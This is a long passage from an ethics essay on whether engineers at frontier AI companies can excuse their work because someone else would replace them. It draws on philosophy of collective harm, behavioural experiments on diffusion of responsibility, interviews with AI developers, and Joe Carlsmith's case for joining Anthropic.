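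An employee who hates what her company may bring about can still intend to do her part in it. Suppose a navigator privately hopes that a raid will fail but plots an accurate course anyway. He still intends to do his part in the raid, and his hopes would matter only if he acted on them, for example by plotting a false course. Similarly, an engineer who disapproves of what a frontier AI company is doing but still writes excellent code for it shares its aim, while one who joins in order to obstruct it does not.

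A better objection is that the crews had orders to burn the city, whereas no AI company is trying to cause a disaster. The engineer intends to do her part in building a more capable system, and the disaster is a possible side effect that everyone involved wants to avoid. If the wrong is the disaster itself, she does not intentionally take part in it.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the company is doing wrong. Its critics accuse it of gambling with other people's lives, not of wanting people to die, and the gamble takes place whether or not it ends badly. The engineer knows about the gamble and intentionally helps carry it out, so on that description she meets Kutz's condition as clearly as the navigator does. An engineer at an outside supplier, whose tools also go into phones and cars, is a harder case, because she may not think of herself as part of the AI project.

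To apply Kutz's principle, the engineer therefore first has to decide whether the company as a whole is acting wrongly, which she cannot do by examining her own intentions. If the company's gamble is justified, taking part in it is not complicity.

Nefsky doubts that participation alone can give someone a reason to act. She uses Parfit's example in which people pour pints of water into a cart for thirsty men in the desert. Someone asks why he should add his pint, since it will give each man only one more drop. Telling him that he would be doing his part in a joint effort doesn't answer his question, because he is asking whether his pint is any use to that effort. If participating means only expressing concern, he could hold up a supportive banner instead of giving his water.

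In 2020, Wieland and van Oeveren tried to explain participation without appealing to intentions. On their account, anyone who adds to the relevant quantity participates, whether that quantity is water in a cart or carbon dioxide in the air. Nefsky replies with a case in which two villains are raising the water in a canal to drown a man who cannot swim, and a passer-by jumps in to save him. The rescuer's body raises the water by an imperceptible and harmless amount. It would be absurd to count him as a participant in the drowning, or to think that this rise gives him any reason to stay out.

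The engineer's case is quite different from that of the man with the pint, and even more different from the rescuer's. Her company pays for her code because it is useful, and the finished system depends on it. Her code makes no difference only because someone else would have written equally good code. Nefsky treats George's job as a separate problem from the water cart. With the cart, the outcome is still open, but the pints seem too small to affect it. George's contribution is not small, but the harm will happen whether or not he makes it. Nefsky thinks the two problems may need different solutions, and she leaves open the possibility that George has a reason based on participation.

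### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, thinks that when an outcome is open, an act can help to bring it about without making a difference to it. She observes that many people vote in large elections because they think a vote does something towards getting their candidate in, though they do not expect the result to depend on it, and she thinks they are right.

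Helping takes more than being one of the causes. Suppose a driver has paid a parking meter until six o'clock, after which parking is free, and then adds another coin. A warden sees time on the meter and does not fine her. The extra coin is part of the reason why, but it was no help, because there was never any danger of a fine for lack of money in the meter. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, uses this example to explain the account that Nefsky published in 2017. As Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets it out, an act of some kind could help to bring about an outcome if two things are true when the person acts:

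1. The outcome may fail to come about, at least partly because too few people act in that way.
2. The outcome may come about, at least partly because enough people do.

In the engineer's case, the act is refusing to work on frontier AI and the outcome is avoiding the disaster. If the companies could replace any number of engineers, no number of refusals would avert the disaster, and hers would be like the extra coin. But if replacements would run out after a few hundred refusals, and nobody knows how many engineers will refuse, her refusal could help even if the company is certain to fill her post. She can therefore have Nefsky's reason to refuse even when her own refusal would make no difference, provided that refusals on a large scale could still change the outcome.

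Nefsky lists three things that affect the strength of a reason to help: how serious the outcome is, how large a contribution the act could make, and how far the outcome is still undecided. Asker argues that the last two can make the reason weak in some of the cases Nefsky wants to explain, especially large and complex ones such as climate change and meat-eating. New laws or technologies may do far more to slow climate change than individual restraint, and too few people may show restraint in time. A person who refrains then has only a small chance of making a small contribution. Nefsky rejects the expected-harm approach partly because the reasons it supplies can be so slight that a minor convenience outweighs them, and Asker thinks Nefsky's account has the same defect.

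This seems to be the main difficulty for the engineer too. The outcome is extremely serious, but governments, investors and the supply of computing power probably affect it more than resignations do. Nefsky could reply that helping is valuable in itself, whatever the odds. But, as Asker points out, defenders of the expected-harm approach could then say the same about having a chance of being pivotal.

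Fanciullo attacks Nefsky's conditions. He replaces the other people at the water cart with 9,999 machines, each exactly as likely to release a pint as the person it replaces. Nefsky's conditions refer to people's acts, and machines do not act, so the one remaining person would have no reason to add his pint. This is odd because his pint does just what it did before. Nefsky could amend the conditions to count water from any source. But Fanciullo then imagines a single machine that will release either all 9,999 pints or none. The person's pint is pointless either way, yet the amended conditions give him a reason to add it. Fanciullo concludes that helping without making a difference gives nobody a reason to act.

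His first case is not decisive, because Nefsky could accept the amendment. The single-machine case is harder to answer. It resembles the situation of an engineer whose whole field depends on one government decision. If ministers will either stop frontier development altogether or leave it alone, whatever engineers do, the engineer's refusal to take part does not seem to help at all.

### A drive on a sunny Sunday

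Walter Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that any principle forbids a contribution that makes no difference. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he imagines driving a gas-guzzling sport utility vehicle on a sunny Sunday just for fun. He accepts that climate change is a grave problem and that governments must deal with it. He denies that he has an obligation to stay at home. He tries one moral principle after another and finds that each either permits the drive or forbids things that are obviously fine. Ned Hettinger, in *It’s Not My Fault*, goes through them in notes for students, including these:

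| Principle | Sinnott-Armstrong's objection |
|---|---|
| Do not make a problem worse | Climate change is worse only if more people or animals suffer, and none will suffer because of this drive |
| Do not express a vice | Having fun in a way that harms nobody is not a vice |
| Do not do what ought to be illegal | Petrol taxes ought to be higher, but no driver has to send the government the difference |
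| Do not join a group whose acts together cause harm | If an airport is so noisy that people miss their flights, one more loud talker does nothing wrong, because the others will talk loudly anyway |
| Do not do what would be terrible if everyone did it | It would be a disaster if nobody had children, but any one person may decide not to |

Sinnott-Armstrong has more trouble with the principle that forbids harming others. He admits that a person can cause harm without being needed for it. Suppose five people are pushing a car over a cliff with someone inside, and three would be enough. A sixth who joins in harms the passenger. He explains this by saying that the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual. A Sunday driver does neither and so does not count as a cause.

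Hettinger doubts both parts of the explanation. Someone who pushed the car for exercise, knowing a passenger was inside, would still be responsible for the death. Slave owners caused harm even when owning slaves was common. Sinnott-Armstrong can answer the second example, because owning a slave is enough to harm someone without anybody else's help, but he has no equally easy answer to the first.

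Even on his own test, the engineer has a weaker defence than the driver. She does not intend any harm, but very few people build frontier AI, so her work is unusual compared with what most people do. It is normal in her office, though. If the verdict depends on whom she is compared with, unusualness is a poor guide to what a person causes.

The airport example is also a weaker objection than it seems. The same reasoning would excuse the sixth person at the cliff, whom Sinnott-Armstrong condemns, since the other five will push anyway. Perhaps it is permissible to join a group whose combined harm is a few missed flights but wrong to join one that kills people, but that would still be a principle about participation.

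In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defended the original view against later critics by arguing that the harm of climate change is emergent, meaning that it belongs to the whole and not to any of the parts. Their comparisons, quoted in Vance (2025), are that plucking one hair does not make a person bald and that a molecule of oil is not a small part of the oil's sliminess. But plucking enough hairs does make a person bald. Hedden's argument about small steps therefore applies here as it did to pain, because if no hair made any difference, the person would still have a full head of hair.

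Other critics reply that a drive has a small expected harm. That reply does not apply to the engineer, because the expected harm from her work is zero. Two other replies do apply to her.

Even a weak reason not to take part is enough when there is almost no reason to take part. A driver who would gain only an hour's amusement from a trip needs only a slight reason to stay at home. An engineer with debts and a sick child has much more to lose by refusing work than a programmer with three other well-paid offers, whose position is closer to the driver's.

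Nefsky gives the other reply. She agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that this particular drive is not wrong, but thinks people have an imperfect obligation to refrain often enough over time, with some choice about when. One Sunday is not enough to tell whether a driver is meeting this obligation. Two years of full-time work, however, is more like a habit of driving everywhere than a single outing, and an engineer who spends her entire career on frontier AI can hardly claim that she will refrain on some other occasion.

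Sinnott-Armstrong thinks individuals do have duties about climate change, but political ones. In his view, it is better to take a pleasure drive while campaigning to make such drives illegal than to stay at home and do nothing more. An engineer could follow his advice by keeping her job and pressing for regulation. Hettinger worries that the argument undermines itself, because if one driver's restraint is too small to matter, one citizen's vote or letter usually is too. The same applies to one of the 1,324 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*.

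### Wiener's letter

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, refused to help a scientist who was working on guided missiles at an aircraft company, though he knew that his refusal would probably achieve nothing directly. The scientist had asked for a copy of a paper that Wiener wrote for the government during the Second World War. In *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly, Wiener (1947) admitted that the man could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, since a government organisation owned it, and that his own protest could therefore only be "pro forma".

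Wiener's main reason is that he does not wish to take part in bombing or poisoning defenceless peoples, and so must be careful about who receives his ideas. His standard is stricter than Kutz's. A professor who posts an old paper to a stranger does not usually intend to do his part in the stranger's project, but for Wiener, knowing what the paper was for was enough to count as taking part. He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a scientist could no longer assume that giving out information was innocent.

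The letter also fits Williams's account of integrity. Wiener hardly mentions his own virtue and writes instead about what missiles do, and about how scientists had given unlimited power to the military, the people they were least inclined to trust with it. He insists on making the decision himself because he will not accept censorship he has no part in.

But some of his reasons do depend on making a difference. He was glad that the paper was hard to find, because this gave him the chance to raise the issue in public, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could make up their own minds. He also did not expect to publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Withholding that work might have delayed something, because no government office had copies of it, so only his refusal to send the old paper tests premise 4.

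In *Pure Science*, a column in the American socialist newspaper Labor Action, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable but "of limited utility". He thought critics with lower moral standards than Wiener's had attacked it successfully because their logic was more consistent.

A year later, in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book on automatic control, Wiener (1948) conceded that scientists could not suppress the new machines and that trying to would only leave the development to the most irresponsible engineers. The older chemist makes much the same point to George, but Wiener concluded that scientists should explain the dangers to the public and keep their own work in fields far from war, such as physiology. He accepted something very like premise 1 but still rejected premise 4.

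### Is building dangerous AI forbidden whatever rivals do?

Wiener believed that guided missiles could only kill civilians indiscriminately, so he had no benefits to weigh against the harm. AI has many benefits, and people who think it might also kill everyone disagree about whether a careful company may build it.

Some critics of Anthropic think no company may build dangerous AI, even if others are already building it. They regard "do not build a doomsday machine" as a rule as plain as "do not murder". They compare the AI companies to political parties whose supporters want to massacre their neighbours. If a country already has two such parties, they argue, nobody may found a third simply because its leaders would be wiser. They also hold the companies' staff responsible, as they would an official who only did the paperwork for a massacre.

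Their opponents see a crucial difference from murder, which is that the victim lives if the murderer holds back, but if a company stops building AI, another may build it and everyone may die anyway. These opponents agree that a company should stop if it were the only one able to build such a system, because stopping would then remove the danger completely. When others may build it too, they think a company is permitted to add some risk of its own if it lowers the total risk.

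Suppose several people are already planning to murder Bob. It would be wrong for an outsider to join them, even with a method slightly less likely to succeed, and even though Bob would probably have died anyway. The prohibition on murder still applies when the victim is doomed, so the fact that others will build AI cannot by itself lift a prohibition on building it.

A surgeon is a better example for the defenders. She may perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient because it improves his chances, although it might kill him. Like an AI company, she isn't trying to kill anyone. The critics answer that her patient has agreed to the operation. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient could not defend herself by saying that it improved his chances, and no AI company has the consent of the people it puts at risk.

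A company might obtain something like consent by warning the public and asking to be stopped. One critic suggests that building such a system might be merely murky, rather than plainly evil, if the company loudly told the public that it was building a potential doomsday machine and campaigned for governments to shut the whole industry down. Amodei's call in September for a slower pace asks for much less. A defender took the suggestion as a concession that the two sides disagreed only about how good the reasons had to be. But the critic's condition does not depend on results, because a company that asks the public to stop it gives people a chance to refuse the risk, and that chance matters even if they do not use it.

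The two sides also disagree about why people should follow rules. The critics say that people are bad at predicting the effects of lying or killing for a good cause, and are most tempted to do so when the stakes are high. The defenders reply that ordinary rules developed in situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, while in this case it may be fatal. They add that a strict rule against risking catastrophe would require a nuclear power to disarm alone, whatever its enemies did. At least one critic finds that conclusion plausible, but many people would reject the rule because of it.

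An absolute rule also needs a threshold for how much added risk it forbids. Nearly everyone who works on AI raises the danger slightly, and people who write about the danger may raise it too by drawing attention to the technology, so a rule against any increase could forbid their warnings. If the rule forbids only large risks, someone has to decide how large, and the critics then have to estimate probabilities as everyone else does. A strong presumption against building such systems avoids this problem better than an absolute ban and would still put the burden of proof on the company.

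The defenders' exception covers people who lower the total risk by taking part. It does not directly help the engineer, because a perfect replacement would do the same work if she refused, so her taking part does not change the risk. She can rely only on her employer's claim that it makes AI safer than it would otherwise be. If the claim is true, she may not be taking part in a wrong. If it is false, having no effect of her own does not excuse her, just as it did not excuse the navigator over Dresden.

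## How people reason when they are one of many: experiments and interviews

Many people feel excused when others would do the same harm without them. Economists have measured how much this changes what people do, mostly in experiments with students and small sums of money. Other researchers have asked AI developers how they see their own part in what they build. Both kinds of research can help the engineer notice when she or a colleague is using the no-difference argument for comfort, though neither can show whether the argument is sound.

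The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with ordinary moral standards do harm without feeling guilty. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways people do it, two of which concern responsibility. Displacement of responsibility means attributing one's conduct to somebody in authority, as an engineer does when she says that management decides what to build. Diffusion of responsibility means spreading it over everyone involved until one's own share feels negligible. Bandura thought that the division of labour encourages diffusion, because each small task looks harmless by itself. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson, students gave other people what they believed were electric shocks. They chose stronger shocks when they shared the responsibility, although dehumanising descriptions of the victims had a larger effect.

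Both terms assume that the person is responsible. A junior programmer who says her director made the decision may only be reporting who made it. Bandura's theory helps explain why people believe such things too easily, but it cannot show that a particular person is wrong to believe them.

### Eight people and eight mice

The economists Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, measured how much money people will give up to avoid doing harm. Participants could take €10 and have a mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, used the same choice to study groups. Their 252 participants, mostly students, watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. Then 124 decided alone, each about one healthy young mouse. The other 128 were in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and everyone in a group chose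 at the same time. Anyone who chose to kill received €10 whatever the others did, and one such choice killed all eight mice.

46.0% of people who decided alone chose to kill, compared with 58.6% of people in groups, a difference that only just reaches statistical significance (*p* = 0.04). All the group mice died because every group contained at least one person who chose to kill, and one was enough. These deaths were mostly due to that rule, since fewer than 1 group in 100 would have spared its mice even if people in groups had behaved as people did alone.

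After choosing, participants in groups estimated the chance that all seven others had chosen to spare the mice, in which case their own choice would have decided the outcome. Those who gave low estimates had chosen to kill much more often than those who gave high ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) report that 17 people guessed that nobody else in their group had chosen to kill, and that only one of the 17 had chosen to kill.

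People who think in terms of expected harm would behave like this. Let *V* be the smallest sum for which someone would kill all eight mice if the decision were hers alone, and let *b* be the chance that she is pivotal. She should take the money when

*b* × *V* ≤ €10

so a person who would want €40 to kill the mice by herself should accept €10 once *b* is 25% or less. With a model of this kind, Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if each had decided alone. They put the average value of *V* at about €71. People who on average thought the mice worth far more than €10 therefore let every one of them die for that sum.

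Participants generally overestimated their chance of being pivotal. If 58.6% of people choose to kill, the chance that seven others all refrain is 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%. Yet about half of the participants put it above 10%, and a quarter put it above 35%. Someone who puts it at 10% should expect her choice to kill 0.8 of a mouse, which is nearly as bad as killing one mouse alone. If she puts it above 12.5%, she should expect to do more harm in the group than alone. So some of those who took the money had a much better excuse than they realised.

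About 18% of the participants who thought they had no chance of being pivotal still refused the money. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but the rest seem to have rejected premise 4 of the no-difference argument, that only the difference a person makes can count against taking part.

Falk and Szech repeated the experiment with 481 people and a charity in place of the mice. Participants could keep €10 or have €15 donated to children with cancer, and in groups of eight, one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation of €120. The share who kept the money was 39.7% among people deciding alone and 58.3% in groups, rising to 72.1% when group members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once one person had taken the money, almost everyone who chose after them took it too.

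All the participants who chose in groups then learned whether someone had destroyed their group's donation, and chose again. Selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups that chose at the same time and by 14.2 points in those that chose in turn. Among people who repeated the choice alone, they rose by less than one point. Falk and colleagues describe a kind of unravelling in which the people who care least take the money, which makes everyone else less likely to be pivotal, so people who care a little more take it too. By the end, each of them can truthfully say that the others would have done it anyway, partly because the others reasoned the same way.

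Since participants gave their estimates after choosing, they might have invented convenient ones. To check this, the researchers asked 87 people who had not taken part in the charity experiment to read its instructions and predict the results for money. Their predictions were very similar to the participants' estimates. So, at least in this experiment, participants were mostly being honest when they predicted that someone else would do it.

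### Markets and repetition

The 2013 experiment instead tested whether markets make people behave worse. A seller and a buyer bargained over how to divide €20, and if they agreed, a mouse died. Of 36 sellers, 72.2% were willing to accept €10 or less, compared with 46.0% of people deciding alone. In a market with several buyers and sellers, prices also fell steeply. The 46.0% figure seems to come from the same 124 people as in the group experiment, so the two results are not independent.

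Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction erodes moral values, but economists soon disputed this. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the same results should be read in the opposite way. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that people deciding alone had chosen once, whereas the traders had bargained for ten rounds. The analysis used each seller's lowest price, so a seller who gave in only once counted as willing to kill a mouse.

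Bartling and colleagues separated the two explanations in an experiment with 666 people. Participants could take money for themselves, but doing so cancelled a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for a leprosy patient's operation in India. The table shows how many were willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Decides without bargaining** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
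| **Bargains in a market** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces the original result. But when the number of rounds is held constant, the market makes no significant difference, and repetition accounts for nearly all of the change. Among people who decided ten times without bargaining, about 40% never changed their price. The rest gave in for less money in some rounds than in others, perhaps because behaving well once made them feel entitled to a lapse. Engineers also face this choice repeatedly, with each new project.

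Even if the original conclusion had survived, the two-person market would have provided little evidence about replaceability. A seller with only one buyer can save the mouse by refusing to trade, so she cannot use the excuse that somebody else would have sold it.

### When someone else takes the deal

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman compared markets in which traders could or could not replace each other. Five buyers and five sellers traded for small profits, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. In one version each person could make at most one trade, and in another at most three, so anyone who held back reduced the total number of trades. In the third version any trader could make all 15 trades, so a person who held back left the profit to someone else. In that version, 83% of participants tried to make the least profitable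 trades, which gave buyer and seller only €0.20 to share, compared with 16% in the one-trade market and 32% in the three-trade market.

To check whether a few unscrupulous traders had produced this result by doing most of the business, the researchers formed groups of people with middling scruples. These groups traded just as much. The researchers also showed participants figures from an earlier session in which either many or few people had traded. Those who saw the busy session traded more. This is stronger evidence than the mouse experiment, because the researchers changed what people believed about others instead of only recording it.

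Participants also rated how socially appropriate such trading was. They found it about equally inappropriate in every version of the market, even though they traded far more when they could replace each other. They seem to have treated replaceability as an excuse, much as Hinton does, rather than as a justification. But they earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, so they may have reported what they thought others would disapprove of instead of their own opinion.

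Others have found that disapproval can hold people back. For *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir ran a series of experiments in which a competitor might take a profitable deal if a participant turned it down on moral grounds. In a 2017 working paper of the same title, they reported that people did not use the replacement excuse (that somebody else would do it anyway) when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could step in. In the published version, they say only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. Most of Ziegler and colleagues' participants broke a fairly clear norm, so a norm is evidently not always enough.

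Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tried to settle the disagreement with a survey of 2,414 Germans. Participants chose between a cheap flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive train, and made similar choices about apples and T-shirts. For a fifth of the participants, the researchers then carried out one of these choices. Someone who had picked the flight received the €25 it saved, and someone who had picked the train triggered a donation that cut carbon dioxide emissions by 156 kg. One group had read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat, while another had read that the seat might stay empty and go to waste.

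In the preliminary results, both messages led people to make more selfish choices, although the two contain opposite forecasts of what others would do. The second had a larger effect. Neither applied to the participants' actual decision, because nobody was going to fly, and anyone who chose the flight prevented a donation that no other participant could make in her place. People apparently accept an excuse without checking that it applies to them.

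According to Ziegler and colleagues, Falk and Szech found in 2016 that almost a third of participants gave up money to make it less clear that a morally questionable outcome depended on them. It is hard to see this as an honest attempt to estimate their own effect on the outcome.

These experiments involved a few euros and decisions that took minutes. An engineer has a salary, a visa or a family at stake, and years to think about her part in the work or avoid thinking about it. She may have stronger motives to believe that she is replaceable, but also more opportunity to find out whether she is.

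### What developers say

David Widder, who researches ethics in software development, led two earlier studies of how developers explain their share of responsibility. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), he and his colleagues interviewed members of an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people. The members valued everyone's freedom to use the code for any purpose, and they tended to believe that technology is neutral and that deepfakes were inevitable anyway. Anyone could inspect the public code for faults, but the members saw little they could do about people who misused it. Even if deepfakes were inevitable, the project changed how many people could make them, because a free tool that works well reaches many people who could never have built their own.

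Widder and Dawn Nafus then interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Modern AI systems combine parts from many sources, and the engineers often thought that preventing harm was the job of whoever came before or after them in the chain. A component's builder can say the harm depends on how the customer uses it, while the customer can say it depends on how the component works. This is diffusion of responsibility in Bandura's sense, but it also reflects a real limit on what each of them knows.

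Tricia Griffin, a lecturer in AI ethics at Maastricht University, interviewed more than 40 senior AI developers for her doctorate. In the university's *AI's moral architects*, she says that the "plausible deniability" of having contributed only a small piece makes it easier to go along. She also blames employers, saying it suits them to treat developers as "code monkeys", replaceable cogs who do not ask awkward questions. Treating developers this way makes the no-difference argument more accurate, because a worker whose task anyone could finish is easier to replace.

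Griffin found that most of the developers knew they faced moral choices but often had nobody to discuss them with. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), a Maastricht article that draws on existing studies of developers, similarly argues that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role but lack a community that would scrutinise their decisions. Griffin says that colleagues at conferences examine a model's technical merits and pay little attention to its ethics. If she is right, the profession has few of the clear norms that Bartling and Özdemir think might limit the excuse.

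In 57 interviews held in 2021 and 2023, 44 AI professionals gave many of the same explanations (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, *Method, Mind, and Morality*, 2026). A salesman described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", so that nobody understands or answers for the whole process. A developer named Divya first said that no specific group was responsible, then said that only developers who knew the data could remove its biases. Participants most often blamed the data. When they discussed hard trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, they consistently left the decision to other people or institutions.

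One exception was Manish, a developer who said that he and his peers could not "blindly close our eyes" and blame the data. Another was Erik, who said that when the government offered his company a project to automate decisions about university scholarships, he blocked it and tried to talk the government out of the idea, though the government could presumably have gone to another supplier. Anthis and colleagues found their participants among people who attended AI events on LinkedIn, and few worked at frontier AI companies. The interviews also predate most of the current debate about slowing down.

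A more recent account comes from inside a frontier AI company, but it is one person's report. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, believed that AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity. In autumn 2025 he spent three weeks visiting the company's offices in several parts of the world and asking colleagues what they thought. In *AI And Jesus In Late 2025*, O'Callahan (2025) reports that most expected AI to match human abilities before long and to devastate paid employment. They generally doubted that this would be good for humanity overall, but they thought it inevitable, reasoning that "if we don't do it, someone else will, and we'll probably do it better".

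O'Callahan does not say how many people he spoke to or how he chose them. He had strong views, so colleagues may have played down their optimism to be polite. He had also heard that some of the strongest critics had already left, which would leave a group more favourable to the work than before. He met no one who was strongly confident that things would go well.

He also asked whether Google would follow OpenAI in offering erotic chat. Some colleagues said they would quit if it did, and he noticed that this was a firmer limit for them than the threat of extinction. The no-difference argument applies at least as well to erotic chat, since a rival was already planning to offer it. Anyone who would resign over that does not really believe that "someone else will do it" makes a job acceptable. Bartling and Özdemir's work suggests that the difference may be due to people sharing a clear norm about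 pornography at work but having none yet about building dangerous AI.

O'Callahan gave the replacement argument less weight because he is a Christian and expects God to judge his own part in speeding up AI. He still thought it made sense to stay for the time being, partly because his work was far removed from making AI more capable. He mostly gave up premise 1, that someone else would do the work anyway, and relied on something closer to premise 2, that a very small difference does not count.

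### Telling an estimate from an excuse

A selfish motive for believing an argument does not refute it. If a participant in the mouse experiment wanted the €10 and told herself that someone else was sure to choose killing, she was greedy but also right, because the chance that her choice would decide the outcome was about 0.2%. An engineer who is bored with her job or likes to feel indispensable may have the opposite bias and conclude too quickly that her work makes a big difference. When a belief is convenient, it makes sense to recheck the evidence for it.

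One way to check the argument is to imagine hearing it from a stranger in another industry. Falk and colleagues quote Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, who responded to a 2016 motion in parliament to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would happily supply the weapons with far fewer scruples. Ziegler and colleagues cite a spokeswoman for McKesson, the largest distributor of opioids in the United States from 2006 to 2012, who said that anyone who thought the company had influenced how many opioids Americans took had misunderstood its role as a distributor. An engineer who finds these replies weak but accepts the same reasoning about her own job should be able to name a relevant difference, such as a longer queue of applicants; her good intentions don't count, because they don't affect who would replace her.

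Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide losses at the energy company Enron, applied this check to himself after serving a prison sentence. He said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it", and he compared the excuse to a murderer's. He may well have been right that he would have been replaced, but he did not think this meant he had done nothing wrong.

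It also helps to ask someone with nothing to gain, as the researchers did with their 87 outsiders. The engineer could describe her employer's hiring to a friend in another field and ask how soon the company would replace her, before giving her own guess. If the friend says six months and she had assumed two weeks, she has learned something about her own reasoning. If she can, she should make her estimate before she sees the salary offer.

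People who excuse their part in a harmful project by saying that someone else would have done the work often apply this argument only to harm. An engineer might tell her manager in a pay review that the launch would have slipped without her, then contradict herself by telling friends that the system would have arrived just as soon if she had never joined. A researcher is also inconsistent if he regards his safety work as irreplaceable but his capabilities work as something anyone would have done, unless he can explain why fewer people are able or willing to do safety work.

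An honest estimate also usually shows that some of a person's work would not get done without them. Someone who says "they'd just hire somebody else" and stops there is ignoring that remainder. In the engineer's case, she would be rounding the share of her work that others would do from 79% up to 100%. If she would rather not ask her manager how long her post would stay empty, she is doing much the same as the participants who paid to make their own part less clear.

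## Staying, objecting or leaving

An engineer who has honestly estimated her effect still has to decide what to do about it, and resigning is only one option.

| Option | What would justify it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and do good from inside | She does something valuable that her replacement would not do, and it outweighs what her work adds to the harm | After a year, she cannot name anything the company did differently because of her |
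| Move to other work at the company | The new work does not speed up the dangerous development | Her objection is to the company and not to her task |
| Object internally | Someone with the power to change the decision will hear her while it is still open | Managers thank her and carry on |
| Speak publicly | She knows something outsiders do not, or they will believe it more readily from her | Other insiders have already made the same point, and speaking would cost her any influence she has |
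| Leave | The good she does there does not outweigh the harm, or the work is wrong to take part in whatever difference she makes | She is one of the few people there who argue for caution, and managers listen to her |

People often try several of these in turn. Sofia Liguori worked at Google DeepMind on machine learning for routing electricity through power grids. She stayed an extra year to organise colleagues against the company's military work and helped stage a demonstration outside its office. According to HR NEWS, in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she resigned in October 2026 after concluding that petitions were not enough and that the staff should have gone on strike.

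Liguori already did harmless work, so a transfer to such work could not have helped her. Kutz's test for complicity is whether someone intends to do her part in what a group does together, and by that test she was hardly complicit in the military contracts. She objected that she could no longer in good faith present the company as building AI for humanity's benefit.

Some of these options also depend on the employer. In May, DeepMind workers demanded the right to refuse projects they morally object to, which would let them change tasks without a manager's goodwill. Andreas Kirsch, who has also left, wrote that staff are scared to speak out because their contracts forbid public criticism of the company. In *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, Paul reports Google's reply that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against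 retaliation.

### Joe Carlsmith's case for joining

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, where he had spent nearly seven years studying the risks of AI, among other things. He joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. His public argument for working at a frontier AI company is unusually useful because he concedes so much to people who oppose doing so.

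He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He believes no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any of them to try. He thinks only the prospect of somebody else building it could justify the attempt (discussed in *Whether to reason from what others will do*). He still thinks some people should work at these companies.

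Part of Carlsmith's case is that a company with the most capable models can study them closely, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour, set an example of good practice and give weight to calls for regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh what it adds to the race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but points out that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. A world without Anthropic looks better if many of them would be doing safety research for governments or universities than if they would all be at OpenAI.

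He wishes he were more sure of this judgement. He also distrusts any argument for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing when doing so would be ruinously expensive.

However, Carlsmith does not think a person's decision has to depend on whether the company does more good than harm. He thinks a worker, by default, strengthens whatever direction the institution is already taking. A good recruiter or accountant makes a company better at what it does, which is harmful if the company does more harm than good. But a person's work can push the other way strongly enough to outweigh this. His examples include Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on AI safety at Anthropic. He would say the same of some people at institutions he considers more harmful than Anthropic.

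Carlsmith also cautions that people should look at each case separately and allow for their own bias, and that a favourable balance of consequences does not settle whether the work is permissible. On permissibility, he mostly reports a strong intuition that some people he knows are right to do such work. The older chemist made the same kind of case for the job to George, granting that the laboratory was doing something bad but claiming that George would make it less bad. Anyone who thinks George was right to refuse will want more than an intuition from Carlsmith.

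### What it takes to outweigh the default

In the invented case, the engineer adds about 21 expected deaths by staying, after allowing for her replacement. Let *G* be the expected number of lives she saves at the company in ways her replacement would not, *H* the expected deaths her work adds, and *E* the expected lives she would save in her best alternative job. Staying does more good than leaving only if

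*G* − *H* > *E*

Suppose *G* is 40, *H* is 21 and *E* is 30. Staying saves 19 lives on balance, so she could truthfully say she does more good than harm there. She should still leave, because she would save 30 elsewhere. Carlsmith applies this comparison to himself. He thinks that if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be because he could do better work somewhere else.

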